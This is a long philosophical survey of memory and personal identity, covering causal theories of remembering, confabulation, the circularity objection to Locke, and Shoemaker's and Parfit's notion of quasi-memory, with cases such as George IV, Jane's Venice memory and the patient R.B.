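In *Remembering* (1966), the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher tried to say what kind of link with the past remembering requires. In several of their examples, a man named Kent is in a car accident and then loses all memory of it in a second accident. Bernecker's *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (2017) retells one version, in which a hypnotist makes Kent believe that he was in an accident at a certain time and place, and by coincidence the description matches the first accident. Kent's belief is true and about the right man, but Martin and Deutscher deny that he remembers, because his account "is not due, even in part, to his observing it".

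In another version, Kent tells a man called Gray about the first accident before he has the second. After the second accident, Gray tells the story back to him, and Kent can again describe what happened. Kent's observation of the first accident is therefore an indirect cause of what he says now, through his original account and Gray's memory of it. But he has only relearned the story, as he might have learned about an accident he wasn't involved in.

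In the third case, a painter paints a detailed scene from his childhood without realising that he ever saw it. According to *Causation in memory* (Andonovski, 2021), Martin and Deutscher thought that if the details are accurate enough, the only reasonable explanation is that he is remembering. On this view, the painter remembers without believing that he does, the reverse of George IV's case. A follower of Locke could set the painter aside, since Locke was interested in what people are conscious of having done or experienced, and the painter is not conscious of having seen the scene. Still, if Martin and Deutscher are right, a person's own opinion does not settle whether he remembers.

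Their analysis, which Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, set out and discuss, has three conditions. Someone remembers a past thing if and only if:

1. within certain limits of accuracy, they now represent it;
2. they observed it, if it was something public such as a car accident, or it was theirs, if it was something private such as an itch;
3. their past experience of it was operative in producing a state, or a series of states, that was finally operative in producing the present representation.

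A person can "represent" the past by saying something or painting it, as well as by having a mental picture. An "operative" cause actually helps to bring about the result, even if something else would have done so in its absence. The second condition refers to the same person twice, as observer and as rememberer, which matters for the circularity objection.

As it stands, the third condition would count the story that Kent got back from Gray as a memory. Martin and Deutscher therefore add clauses to exclude deviant causal chains, in which an experience leads to a later account of it without the person remembering it. One clause requires the experience itself to be operative when a person responds to a prompt, which excludes people who can describe an event only because someone told them about it.

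Another condition limits how much the prompt may supply, because in Gray's case the prompt came from Kent's experience. Prompts often help us remember, but someone who can give back no more than the prompt contained is only repeating it. In a later variant by Deutscher, Kent does remember. The accident begins to come back to him as Gray talks, and he feels on the verge of recalling far more than Gray has told him.

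The last clause requires a memory trace, a state that the experience produces and that lasts until the person remembers. The trace must be a "structural analogue" of the event, somewhat as the groove in a gramophone record corresponds to the music. It need not match every feature of the event, but it must have at least as many features as there are details the person can relate.

Martin and Deutscher use two examples to reject the rule that the causal chain must stay inside the person's body. In the first, a student who cannot remember some chemical formulae inscribes them on his palm with a hot needle, then reads them by touch in the examination. The chain never leaves his body, but he doesn't remember what he read in the chemistry book. In the second, creatures each receive a metal box at birth and can remember nothing when separated from it. When connected to it, they simply remember as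 we do, without consulting it as someone might consult a diary. Where the trace is kept therefore does not matter, as long as it plays the right part in remembering.

Wiggins thinks Martin and Deutscher showed that we cannot describe the right kind of causal link without mentioning a trace. He further concludes that remembering requires some kind of matter to carry the trace from the event to the recollection. He does not think an imprint on an immaterial soul would help, because we can understand such an imprint only by picturing the soul as a kind of material. This is a problem for anyone who accepts the causal analysis and also hopes, as Locke allowed, that consciousness might pass from one soul to another.

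The analysis correctly excludes George IV's apparent memory, which no doubt drew on traces of a tour and of conversations, but not of a charge. Cases of duplication are harder. Wiggins imagines that the consciousness of a person who planted a fig tree divides, leaving two people who both remember planting it and meet every causal requirement. If memory were enough for identity, they would be the same person, yet "one may shout and the other may sulk" when they quarrel over the tree. The causal condition excludes false memories, but a criterion of identity also needs a rule against branching, like the one in the account that Parfit discusses.

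### Confabulations that happen to be true

Many definitions of confabulation require that what the person says be false. Bernecker objects that it can be true by luck. A hypochondriac might, on little or no evidence, seem to remember having had thyroid cancer, when he really did have it but no doctor ever found it. A patient who can no longer recall the facts of his own life might make up an age for himself that happens to be correct.

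Other writers define confabulations as memories without good grounds, but Bernecker argues that genuine memories can lack good grounds too. He imagines that Jill learns that Kennedy was assassinated in 1963, and that her friends later show her convincing evidence, as a practical joke, that it was 1964. If she keeps believing it was 1963, she still remembers the date, although she is no longer justified in believing it. Conversely, confabulations can fit so well with a person's other beliefs that they would be justified under some theories of justification.

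Bernecker himself defines confabulation by its causal history. When someone genuinely remembers an event, what they seem to remember depends on how they represented it at the time. Had they represented it differently, they would now seem to remember it differently. Confabulation lacks this dependence, either because the person never had a corresponding experience or because their apparent memory matches it only by coincidence. George IV had no experience of leading a charge, so on this account he was confabulating, and would have been even if he had got every detail right.

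Another of Bernecker's examples shows why it isn't enough for the experience to be a cause of the apparent memory. Jane is severely depressed and convinced that nobody likes her, and whenever someone is friendly to her, she later seems to remember them being unfriendly. One day she meets Jennifer, who openly dislikes her, and afterwards she seems to remember Jennifer being unfriendly. Her apparent memory is true, and the meeting helped to cause it. But if Jennifer had been friendly, Jane would have the same apparent memory, so Bernecker denies that she remembers how Jennifer treated her.

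Bernecker also states the dependence more simply, saying that if Jane had not represented the event then, she would not represent it now. This looks too strict. Suppose that Kent clearly remembers his accident, but that if he had been unconscious at the time, his sister would have described it to him so well that he would now picture it the same way. Kent fails the simpler test, but he obviously remembers. Martin and Deutscher allow for this with their notion of an operative cause, because they consider where his picture actually came from.

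Bernecker is more permissive than Martin and Deutscher in another respect. He imagines a hypnotist who would not have given Kent the belief unless it was true, so the match between Kent's apparent memory and the accident is no longer a coincidence. Bernecker is inclined to accept deviant causal chains like this one, provided that the apparent memory would vary with the past experience across a wide range of cases. This may be acceptable in a theory of memory, where we can assume that the experience was Kent's, but we cannot assume that in a theory of identity. If a scrupulous hypnotist gave George IV an officer's recollections, and would have given him different ones had the charge gone differently, the King's apparent memories would track the officer's experience very well. A memory criterion that accepted this causal route would imply that the King was the officer. Martin and Deutscher's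 stricter limits on prompting would exclude it, because the King could repeat only what the hypnotist had supplied.

Neither version gives people a test they can apply to their own memories. Bernecker describes someone who seems to remember putting a key in a drawer, opens the drawer and finds the key. Finding it proves little, because someone else could have put it there. A friend who claims to have watched can only offer another memory, which might also be false. Bernecker concludes that we cannot confirm any memory without relying on other memories, though he thinks experiments can provide indirect evidence of whether one state depends on another.

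### Remembering without a causal link

The causal analysis fits badly with the evidence that people partly construct their memories each time they remember. Sutton and Windhorst describe a witness who sees a car crash in poor light and remembers one of the cars as blue, when it was green. Someone tells him the right colour, and in time he seems to remember a green car. His new recollection is more accurate than the old one, but the correct colour comes from what he was told, not from the crash. Sutton and Windhorst think that cases like this might force the causal theory to stop requiring either accuracy or an unbroken causal chain. A less drastic answer is that the witness remembers the crash and has merely learned the colour. But this assumes that we can separate the remembered parts of a recollection from the added ones, and Sutton and Windhorst doubt that each experience has its own single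 trace that would let us do so.

The philosopher Kirk Michaelian argues that a successful memory need not have any causal link to the event. On his simulation theory, to remember is to imagine an event in one's past, using a system that can also imagine the future. The system may use information from the original experience, from other people, and from the person's general knowledge of such events. A successful memory has to be accurate, come from a system that reliably produces accurate representations, and include something the rememberer contributed.

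The theory can account for many of the cases that seemed to show that a memory must be caused by the event. When Kent repeats what Gray has told him, he contributes nothing of his own. An unreliable system might produce a true representation by luck, which Michaelian calls veridical confabulation. So he and Bernecker agree that a confabulation can be true, but disagree about what is wrong with it. The cases involving Kent therefore don't decide between the two theories.

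Bernecker's main objection is that Michaelian does not explain why memory is reliable. If recollections usually match past events, something must account for the match, and Bernecker sees no explanation except a causal process connecting them. Andonovski replies that this conflates two claims. One is that every genuine memory must have an appropriate causal link to the experience it represents. The other is that causal links best explain why memory in general is reliable, meaning that it is accurate well over half the time.

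He illustrates the second claim with a lottery. If someone keeps winning, we rightly suspect that information about the numbers is reaching them. But a person can also win once by chance, and a recollection may be accurate without being caused by the event, especially if we don't demand much accuracy. Even when the event does explain the accuracy, it may do so in the wrong way. Someone who writes down an experience, forgets it completely and reads the note years later will describe it correctly because of the experience, but they are not remembering it.

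Andonovski makes the same reply to an argument by Markus Werning, who starts from the principle that events must be causally connected if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Werning argues that a reliable memory system produces recollections that are correlated with past events in this way, so there must be causal connections between them. Andonovski replies that even if this is sound, it doesn't show that each memory has the right kind of causal connection. He also thinks that Michaelian may be able to accept a causal explanation of reliability. If so, Bernecker's objection doesn't refute the simulation theory, which denies only that every memory needs a causal link.

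Vanbeveren-Lee (2025) argues that some modern followers of Locke should adopt the most radical form of the simulation theory. The argument appears in *Identity-Less Personal Past*, a master's thesis on how far these philosophers' theories depend on causal theories of memory. Causal theories require the rememberer to have had the original experience, so they assume the identity that memory is supposed to explain. Milder versions of the simulation theory that keep this requirement have the same problem. Radical simulationism drops both the requirement and the causal link, and Vanbeveren-Lee concludes that memory could then constitute identity without circularity.

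But the causal requirement also helped the memory theory avoid the conclusion that George IV fought in the battle. Suppose that his imagination was generally reliable, and that he used his tour of the field and the soldiers' stories to form an accurate picture of C's charge as C saw it. Simulationists could not then reject the picture as inaccurate or unreliably produced, or say that he contributed nothing to it. They could say that it isn't a memory because the charge isn't part of the King's personal past, but that presupposes that the King is not C. Vanbeveren-Lee suggests that source monitoring, the process by which people judge where their thoughts came from, can separate memory from imagination. This might exclude the King, who mistook hearsay for experience. But it would disqualify his apparent memory because of its origin, and so bring back the causal history that simulationists had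 dropped from the theory.

If Michaelian is right, a memory criterion loses its best means of distinguishing George IV from the officer without first deciding who is who. On the causal theory, something passes from the experience to the recollection, and we can at least try to trace it. Without that link, a memory could be related to someone's past only by fitting it, as Charles's claims fit Fawkes's life. Memory could still be good evidence of who someone is, because a reliable memory system usually represents its owner's past accurately. But it would be much harder to maintain that remembering a deed makes someone the person who did it.

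A defender of Locke could grant Michaelian that ordinary remembering needs no causal link, but still argue that personal identity consists in having apparent memories that past experience caused in a suitable way. Some recollections that most people would call memories would then not count towards personal identity. The man who saw the crash would be linked to his earlier self by his memory of the impact, but not by his memory of the car's colour, even though he now has the colour right.

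## The charge of circularity and the reply from quasi-memory

A defender of Locke who rejects George IV's apparent memory of Waterloo has to say what is wrong with it. The natural answer is that another man led the charge. But that is a claim about who was who in 1815, and the memory theory was supposed to explain what makes such claims true. Philosophers call this complaint the circularity objection. In full, it is a dilemma:

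1. On the memory criterion, a later person is the same as an earlier one because the later remembers what the earlier did or experienced.
2. "Remembers" here means having either an apparent memory or a genuine one.
3. If an apparent memory is enough, false memories count, and George IV led a charge at Waterloo.
4. If the memory must be genuine, the rememberer must have done the deed, since nobody can genuinely remember doing what someone else did.
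5. In that case, to say that K genuinely remembers leading the charge is already to say that K is the person who led it.
6. An account of what it is to be the same person cannot assume that someone is the same person.
7. So the memory criterion is either false or circular.

Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, compares the genuine-memory option to defining "red" by saying that a thing is red if somebody knows that it is red. The statement is true, but nobody could learn from it what red is. Shoemaker separates this problem from the historian's difficulty, which is that we apparently have to find out whether K was there before we can tell whether he remembers.

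The sixth premise is open to some doubt. In the course notes *Circularity objection*, Green (1999) suggests that Locke may have wanted mainly to show that being the same person does not depend on having the same soul. A circular account could still show that. Green finds this answer unsatisfying, and false memory gives us a good reason to agree. If the criterion is circular, we can't decide whether K's apparent memory of the charge is genuine until we know whether K was the officer.

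### Butler and his forerunners

The English clergyman Joseph Butler, in *Of Personal Identity*, gave the objection its classic wording in 1736. He thought it obvious that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity", just as knowing a truth cannot be what makes it true. My knowledge that the back door is locked depends on the door's being locked, so it can't be what makes the door locked. Similarly, Butler thought, I can be conscious of being the person who locked it only if I am that person already.

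Butler also had a theory of how Locke went wrong. Nobody counts as a person without being conscious, so people might say, loosely, that consciousness makes someone a person, and then wrongly conclude that it makes someone the *same* person. Butler thought that sameness of person needs no definition. He held that we see that two triangles are alike by comparing them, and that we see that we are the same as we were twenty years ago by comparing our consciousness of ourselves at the two times. In his view, a living being's past deeds are its own "prior to all consideration of its remembering or forgetting".

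Butler was less helpful about false memory. He held that anyone who reflects on a past action is as certain that he did it as that it was done at all. George IV, if he was sincere, was equally certain of both. Butler asks whether our memories might deceive us about who we are, and replies that we could raise the same doubt about any proof, because following a proof takes memory too. This is a fair answer to someone who distrusts all memory, but it does not address Wellington, who had a particular reason to doubt the King's.

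Others had made the objection before Butler. Strawson traces it to a dispute between two English clergymen, William Sherlock and Robert South. In 1690 Sherlock tried to explain the persons of the Trinity in terms of self-consciousness, and in 1693 South objected that this was circular. Locke's chapter appeared a year later, so South cannot have had it in mind. John Sergeant turned the objection against Locke in 1697. Leibniz later wrote something similar in his *New Essays*, though Butler could not have read it. Strawson considers South's objection valid against Sherlock but not against Locke, because he thinks Locke did not mean memory by "consciousness". Even if Strawson is right about Locke, modern defenders of the memory criterion do mean memory, so they still need to answer the objection.

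Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, finds two possible objections in Butler's sentence. The first is the dilemma above. The second is that when we remember, we are directly aware of ourselves as a lasting thing, separate from our brains, bodies and experiences. Parfit answers the second with a story about a machine that records the state of a man's cells on Earth and builds an exact replica of him on Mars. Just before he presses the button, the man thinks "Snow is falling". Minutes later the replica wakes up, seems to remember having just thought this, and then thinks "So it must be cold". The replica takes both thoughts to be his own, but the man on Earth, who is still alive in this version of the story, had the first one. If the replica's state of mind is just like that of someone who had both thoughts, then being in that state does not show anyone that a single self has lasted from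 one thought to the next.

### Shoemaker's definition

The second premise of the dilemma allows only two kinds of memory. Shoemaker replied by describing a third, quasi-memory, which requires more than seeming to remember but does not require that the past belonged to the rememberer. Someone who claims to remember an event implies that they were aware of it at the time, while a claim to quasi-remember it implies only that "someone or other" was. Ordinary remembering is then a special case of quasi-memory, in which that someone is oneself.

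Shoemaker first tried leaving out any causal condition, so that a quasi-memory had only to match some past experience. Quasi-memories defined this way were almost useless as a source of knowledge. A person might quasi-remember a stone rolling all the way down a hill when one observer had seen a stone roll down the upper half of one hill and another had seen a different stone roll down the lower half of a different hill. No one could be sure, either, that a quasi-remembered explosion happened in New York rather than in an exact duplicate of New York in a distant galaxy. With ordinary memory, we can rule out the duplicate because we know the rememberer has never been there.

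He therefore added that the past experience must cause the quasi-memory in an appropriate way. If causes operate through an unbroken path in space and time, an investigator could in principle follow the path back and find out where and when the experience took place, and so who had it. The identification would come at the end of the inquiry. In Parfit's version of the definition, someone accurately quasi-remembers an experience if three things are true:

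1. they seem to remember having it;
2. somebody really had it;
3. their apparent memory depends on it causally, "in the right kind of way".

The definition excludes George IV's apparent memory of the charge on both versions of his story. If nobody led a charge like the one he described, the apparent memory fails the second condition. If an officer of the German Legion did lead one, it meets the second but fails the third, because the King's picture of the charge was second-hand. We can reach either verdict without asking whether the King was the officer. By contrast, his memory of hearing the news at dinner meets all three conditions, since somebody heard the news and the experience left a trace that later produced the memory.

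Quasi-remembering an experience does not by itself make someone the person who had it. Shoemaker's criterion also rules out branching, to exclude duplicates like Edwards's. But where chains of the right kind never split or merge, he argued, the experiences and quasi-memories they connect all belong to one person, and quasi-remembering is simply remembering. He thought this was true of the actual world, and that it was the kernel of truth in the idea that identity consists in memory.

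A few quasi-memories from someone else need not undermine an account of identity based on quasi-memory. Shoemaker imagines a world in which blood stores memories, so that a transfusion sometimes gives the patient a few of the donor's. He compares the donor's contribution to a tributary flowing into a river. The patient and the donor each remain the same person as long as the patient's own memories outnumber those from any one donor. Otherwise, the donor's memories would be the main stream, not the tributary. Parfit also discounts a few such links. He appeals to overlapping chains of many quasi-memories, and counts the connections as strong if there are at least half as many over each day as in most actual lives.

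### Jane's memory of Venice

In Parfit's best-known example of quasi-memory, Jane agrees to let surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. When she wakes, she seems to remember walking across a marble square, hearing pigeons and gulls, and looking over green water at a white church against a thundercloud. She recognises the church from photographs as San Giorgio in Venice. She has never been to Italy, but Paul often goes there.

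She also seems to remember a flash of lightning that forked and struck both the church's bell tower and the red funnel of a passing tugboat. She asks Paul, who remembers it too and has kept the newspaper that reported it. Parfit concludes that Jane should not dismiss her apparent memory as a delusion, because it accurately represents how the lightning looked to Paul. If she concludes that she was in Venice, she is wrong about who saw the lightning, but not about how it looked.

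A second patient's surgeon might instead make up a Venetian scene and build a trace for it from nothing. The resulting apparent memory might be as vivid as Jane's, perhaps even exactly like it. But it is not a quasi-memory, because no one's experience produced it, and it would not become one if a tourist happened to have seen just such a flash of lightning. It is an implanted memory, whereas Jane's is a copy of one that began with an event. Later in the same chapter, Parfit describes a similar patient, a prisoner whose surgeon gives him apparent memories of Napoleon's life, including one of reviewing the Imperial Guard. Parfit calls these memories "delusory", even though Napoleon did review his Guard.

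According to Parfit, we ordinarily assume that what we remember happened to us, but this belief is "separable" from the rest of the memory. On his view, Jane can have everything else that makes up a memory and leave open whose experience it was. If she seems to remember shaving a beard and seeing Paul's face in the mirror, she can easily tell that the experience was Paul's. With a half-remembered tune, she might never find out whether she or Paul had heard it. Much of the later debate is about whether it makes sense to separate the belief from the memory in this way.

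### Whether memories present the past as one's own

Gareth Evans and John McDowell thought that quasi-memory does not answer the charge of circularity. Their objection builds on something Shoemaker himself had pointed out. Suppose a woman remembers her friend John shouting a slogan at a rally. Her memory could be accurate while she is wrong about who shouted, because the man may have been someone who looked just like John. If she remembers shouting it herself, however, she may have misremembered the whole incident, but she can't have an accurate memory of shouting and be wrong only in thinking it was her. Philosophers call such judgements immune to error through misidentification.

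Critics of quasi-memory take this to show that remembering does not give the woman two separate pieces of information, that someone shouted and that she was the one who did. If she comes to doubt that she shouted, she ordinarily loses her reason for thinking that anybody did, because an apparent memory already presents the past as one's own. We can get quasi-memory only by starting with memory and removing part of its content. Roache, in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, reports that McDowell, Quassim Cassam and David Wiggins all consider Parfit's notion "parasitic on the idea of memory", and conclude that it cannot replace memory in a theory of identity. If they are right, Butler's objection applies again, because quasi-memory depends on memory and memory presupposes identity.

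Jane's case gives the critics some support, because her quasi-memories do not give her knowledge in quite the way that memory does. Parfit concedes that they can give her knowledge of Paul's life only if she knows roughly how they were caused, whereas nobody needs to know anything about memory traces to learn from an ordinary memory. If the surgeons had told Jane nothing, she would have believed that she had been to Venice. Once they tell her, she has to work out what Paul saw, much as she might from his photographs.

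It is less clear that this harms the criterion. Lockeans need quasi-memory as a relation between an earlier experience and a later state, and that relation can hold whether or not anybody knows about it. We may well have to learn what quasi-memory is by starting from memory, but the idea we learn first need not be the one that explains the other. A child may learn what a parent is by first learning what a mother is, even though being a mother consists partly in being a parent, and not the other way round.

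Roache (2006), in *A defence of quasi-memory*, argues that quasi-memory does separate memory from identity. From quasi-remembering a deed I can infer that somebody did it, but a theory of identity has to settle whether that person was me. In her later paper she grants that the charge of parasitism holds against quasi-memory as Parfit introduced it, but she thinks a weaker notion is enough to support his main conclusion, that identity is not what matters in survival. This saves Parfit's conclusion, but a follower of Locke who wants identity itself to consist in quasi-memory may need the stronger notion.

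*Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (Buford 2009) criticises McDowell more directly, using Annalisa Coliva's distinction between two types of immunity to misidentification. Shoemaker's original paper already suggests why one type might survive without the other. When I think it was John who saw a canary, I may have mistaken someone else for John at the time, or I may have recognised him wrongly from my memory of his face. If I quasi-remember seeing the canary, and someone else saw it, I have made neither mistake, because I never picked out a figure in the scene and took it for myself. My only error is to believe that the causal chain behind my quasi-memory never branched. Such judgements can therefore be free of the usual errors of recognition without guaranteeing that the past was mine.

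### Memories in the wrong mind

In 1990, Marya Schechtman raised a different objection to quasi-memory, which Klein and Nichols (2012) set out in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*. She says that to have a delusion is to seem to remember an experience one did not have and to take it for one's own. A person with a quasi-memory is supposed to avoid this by taking no view about whose experience it was. But Schechtman argues that "simply deleting the 'nametag'" from a memory does not stop it being delusional, because its being mine is present throughout its content.

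Jane's quasi-memory of shaving illustrates the difficulty. To Paul, the face in the mirror is his own and the morning is ordinary. If Jane's apparent memory keeps that sense of familiarity, it misrepresents her own face to her and seems delusional. If the face strikes her as a stranger's, she does not have Paul's memory, because nothing about that morning was strange to him. We could remove everything that depends on whose life it was, leaving only an image of a razor and a chin. Schechtman thinks that such a memory is no longer delusional, but has also lost what made memory seem relevant to identity.

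She is probably right that moving a single memory into a stranger's mind would change it, perhaps beyond recognition. But the memory criterion does not depend on such transplants. Lockeans introduced quasi-memory to describe the links within an ordinary life, where each recollection arises in a mind already familiar with the people, habits and places it involves. If nobody could quasi-remember another person's experience, every quasi-memory would be of one's own past. The definition would still not be circular, because it does not mention whose past is remembered.

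A better version of her objection holds that the memory's content refers to the rememberer and so already involves personal identity. George IV's case suggests an answer. His apparent memory presented the charge as something he had done, although he had not done it, so an apparent memory can misrepresent an event as part of one's own past. Parfit makes a similar point about thoughts in general. Describing what someone is thinking may require mentioning persons, but this does not commit us to any view about who, if anyone, is doing the thinking. Defenders of quasi-memory can therefore accept that Jane's apparent memory represents her as having been in Venice, as long as they deny that it must be right about this to be a quasi-memory.

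### The patient who did not own his memories

Klein and Nichols think they have found a real man whose memories did not feel like his own. In 2002 a car hit R.B., a forty-three-year-old engineer, while he was cycling, breaking his ribs and pelvis and injuring his head. About two months after he left hospital, when he was no longer taking painkillers, he described what it was like to recall his life before the accident. He could answer questions about where he had lived and who his friends were, but said that he did not "own" these memories.

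He insisted that he was recalling scenes and not just facts. He could clearly picture a childhood visit to the beach in New London with his family, but it was "as if I was looking at a photo of someone else's vacation." He could also recall evenings studying with friends at MIT. He did own the fact that he had a degree from there, and he never doubted intellectually that the scenes came from his life. Other people confirmed the events he described. His memories of what he did after the injury felt normal. Ownership of the older ones came back one at a time, in no order he could see, and after about eight months he felt that he owned them all.

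Most psychologists distinguish episodic memory, in which we recall an event as something experienced at a particular time and place, from semantic memory, which contains facts such as the capital of California. Klein and Nichols argue that R.B.'s recollections were episodic, and that the accident had disabled whatever normally marks such memories as "mine". If so, his case is a counterexample to Schechtman's claim that the content of a memory cannot be separated from the sense that it is one's own. His recollections were accurate and he could summon them at will, so they were not delusions. Yet he regarded the child on the beach as somebody else, much as he regarded his mother on the same beach.

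Roache does not think that R.B.'s words support this. R.B. said that his memory of MIT "has the feeling of imagining", and compared what he knew of his past to what he knew of the Civil War. When he said that the beach scene was "not my memory", Klein and Nichols put the stress on "my", but he might equally have meant that it did not feel like a *memory*. Roache compares this with cryptomnesia, in which someone mistakes a memory for a new idea. A judge concluded that this had happened to George Harrison, who used the tune of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord" without realising that he had heard it before. Roache uses the comparison only to show that a real memory can seem freshly imagined, and does not claim that R.B. had cryptomnesia.

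Her reading fits some of R.B.'s remarks better than others. He also said that he did not feel sad about being unable to walk, because he knew he had once been able to, "but it wasn't 'me' who once could walk". This remark is about who had walked, not whether he was remembering or imagining it. Perhaps his injury affected both his sense of who had done things and his sense of whether he was remembering them, and he may no longer have been able to tell the two apart by the time he was asked.

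Whether R.B. had quasi-memories at all depends on who is right. Parfit's first condition is that the person seems to remember having the experience. If Roache is right, R.B. seemed to himself to be imagining it, so he fails that condition and is more like Martin and Deutscher's painter, who remembers a scene from childhood without realising that he ever saw it. If Klein and Nichols are right, R.B. comes close to what Parfit described, and Roache points out that his case would then support Parfit's claim that the belief in ownership is separable.

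Even on their reading, R.B. was recalling events from the life of the same human being, so his case can't show that one person could quasi-remember another's experiences. It also can't establish how memory normally works, because it rests on one man's description of his own state of mind after an injury that also affected his attention and speech. Klein and Nichols knew of only two earlier patients who were at all similar, and did not think either matched him. A single case can show that something is possible, and this one suggests that a person can recall a scene accurately without feeling that they were there.

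Roache adds that such memories could not be the normal kind. Memory lets us know about our past without having to work it out, and for that we have to be able to tell remembering from imagining. R.B. could rely on inference for eight months, noticing how well the scenes fitted together, because he had already had forty-three years of normal memory. Someone who had never had the feeling of remembering would have no known memories to compare the scenes with. This limits what Klein and Nichols can conclude about memory in general, but it doesn't affect their more modest claim that the feeling of ownership failed in R.B.'s case.

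### Burge and the Parfit people

Tyler Burge also denied that quasi-memory could answer the circularity objection. His argument concerns attitudes *de se*, those a person has about himself as himself. A man who sees in a mirror that somebody's coat is on fire, without realising that the coat is his, has a belief about himself but not a belief *de se*, and it won't make him reach for water. Burge holds that memory has to preserve *de se* attitudes. If it does, memory passes on knowledge only within one person's life, and there is no more basic kind of memory that leaves open whose life it comes from.

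Shoemaker (2009), in *Careers and quareers*, replied by imagining creatures he calls Parfit people. They are psychologically just like us, except that at twenty-one each splits in two like an amoeba, and only one offshoot is allowed to live. The survivor is not strictly the same person as the one who split, so many of its childhood memories are quasi-memories of somebody else's childhood. But it carries on the original's plans, friendships and knowledge. Shoemaker calls the two lives joined a "quareer", and argues that it has the same psychological continuity as an ordinary human career.

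Burge's account implies that Parfit people are impossible, but Shoemaker sees nothing in the facts about memory that rules them out. He says that attitudes tied to a creature's quareer would do as well as the attitudes about itself that Burge thinks it needs. A survivor who seems to remember learning to swim is as justified as we are in diving into a lake, and it makes no practical difference that the person who split took the lessons. Burge's defenders could reply that the survivor is the person who learned to swim, since no other offshoot is still alive. Shoemaker's example works only if we accept that splitting ends one life and starts others, as his ban on branching implies.

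In the same paper Shoemaker argued that Lockeans can answer the circularity objection without quasi-memory. Memories, intentions and other mental states have typical causes and effects, many of which involve the person who has the state. An intention to post a letter tomorrow, for example, tends to lead the same person to post it. So we can't fully describe an intention without saying something about how persons last through time, and on Shoemaker's view we can't say how persons last without mentioning states such as intentions. He proposed a "package deal" that defines these mental states and the persistence of persons together.

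In chess, nobody can explain what a king is without mentioning check, or what check is without mentioning the king, but the rules can legitimately explain both together. If the same is true of memory and persons, we can accept the fourth and fifth premises of the dilemma, because a genuine memory may well imply that the rememberer was there. The mistake is then in the sixth premise, which would require us to define everything else before we could define persons.

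The package deal gives a plausible verdict on George IV. In the pattern of causes and effects that makes up a person's life, an officer's experience of a charge later produces memories in that officer, and the King's dinner-table story does not fit this pattern. But Shoemaker's own example raises a doubt about whether the pattern is enough. If attitudes tied to quareers would work as well as attitudes tied to careers, the causes and effects alone may not determine which of the two is the life of a single person. Lockeans would then need another reason for choosing, such as the rule against branching.

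### The right kind of cause

For defenders of quasi-memory, most of the difficulty now lies in explaining the phrase "in the right kind of way". The neurologist Oliver Sacks, whose story Roache retells, was certain he had seen a bomb fall near his family's house during the Second World War. His brother Michael told him the two of them had been away at the time, and that their older brother David had described it in a vivid letter. The bomb was real, David had been there, and his experience helped produce the scene in Sacks's mind. If a letter is the right kind of cause, then Sacks quasi-remembered the bomb, and an officer's stories might have enabled George IV to quasi-remember the charge.

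One way to exclude the letter is to require that a quasi-memory depend on the experience in the same way an ordinary memory does. Lee, in *q-Memory (Parfit)*, quotes a version of Parfit's definition with this requirement. But in ordinary remembering, the trace stays in one person's head. If the same must be true of quasi-memory, Jane does not quasi-remember Venice, and the definition assumes the personal identity it was supposed to leave open. If not, we need to know which features of ordinary remembering the causal chain must share. Shoemaker answered that the chain should be as much like ordinary remembering as it can be while still sometimes connecting different people. He declined to give a general account because he thought the right kind of cause was easier to recognise in particular cases.

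Shoemaker's main example is a man he calls Brownson, who has Brown's brain in Robinson's body and claims to remember Brown's life. Shoemaker thinks the match between Brownson's claims and Brown's past is not nearly enough to show that Brownson is Brown. Nor can we argue that Brownson has retained Brown's knowledge, because only Brown could retain it. But we know that brains store memories and that this brain was Brown's. If Brown's life had gone differently, Brownson would now seem to remember it differently. Shoemaker concludes that Brownson is Brown because Brownson's apparent memories depend on Brown's life in this way and no one else has the same memories.

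This argument relies heavily on the brain. Shoemaker can say that the brain serves only as evidence of the causal link. But if only the same brain could ever provide that link, it would be tempting to drop memory from the theory and say that people last as long as their brains do. Parfit describes a case in which quasi-memory would not depend on having the same brain. A Japanese woman seems to remember life as a Celtic warrior, and tells archaeologists where the warrior buried a bracelet shaped like two fighting dragons. They find it in ground undisturbed for two thousand years. Parfit thinks that if most people alive could make such predictions, and we could find no other explanation, we might have to accept that they had quasi-memories of past lives, carried by something other than a brain. There is no such evidence, but the example shows that a brain is not part of the concept of quasi-memory.

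It is harder to say what quasi-memory requires. Bernecker requires that what someone seems to remember depend on how they experienced the event. We can require only that it depend on how *somebody* experienced the event, so that the condition doesn't presuppose that the rememberer and the person who had the experience are the same. But an apparent memory that came from a letter could also meet this condition, because a conscientious letter-writer would have described the bomb differently if it had fallen differently. Martin and Deutscher's memory trace looks more promising. They required the rememberer to have observed the event, but we can again require only that somebody did. Their example of creatures with metal boxes suggests that the trace need not be in a brain.

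We would still have to explain why copying a trace can give Jane one of Paul's memories when a letter could not give Sacks one of his brother David's. Perhaps this is because Sacks had to understand a description and imagine what it described, whereas Jane's copied trace produced the scene directly. A Lockean could therefore require that the details of an experience reach the later apparent memory without one person describing them and another imagining them. This condition can be stated without mentioning the same person or the same brain. But people fill out their ordinary memories with what others have told them, as the witness to the car crash did with the colour of the car. The condition would exclude the colour and keep the crash, but in many recollections it would be hard to tell which details came from the experience and which from other people.

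## False memories in people: delusion, confabulation, suggestion and false confession

The witness to the car crash took the colour of one car from what other people told him. Since the 1990s psychologists have studied whether other people can implant a memory of a whole episode, and police interrogators have sometimes done so unintentionally. Illness can also leave people with memories of things that never happened, without any suggestion from others. George IV may only have been teasing Wellington, but in several of the cases below there is better evidence that the person was sincere. In some of them the apparent memory was of a crime.

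### Delusional memory and confabulation

*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a confabulating patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had brought a friend to the neurology department that day, and that the friend's neurologist had realised MG had neurological problems too and sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist did not suspect that anything was wrong. Confabulations are typically this plausible. Most consist of habits, repeated events or well-learned information that the patient mistakes for one particular episode, so a listener who doesn't know the patient's life has no reason to doubt them.

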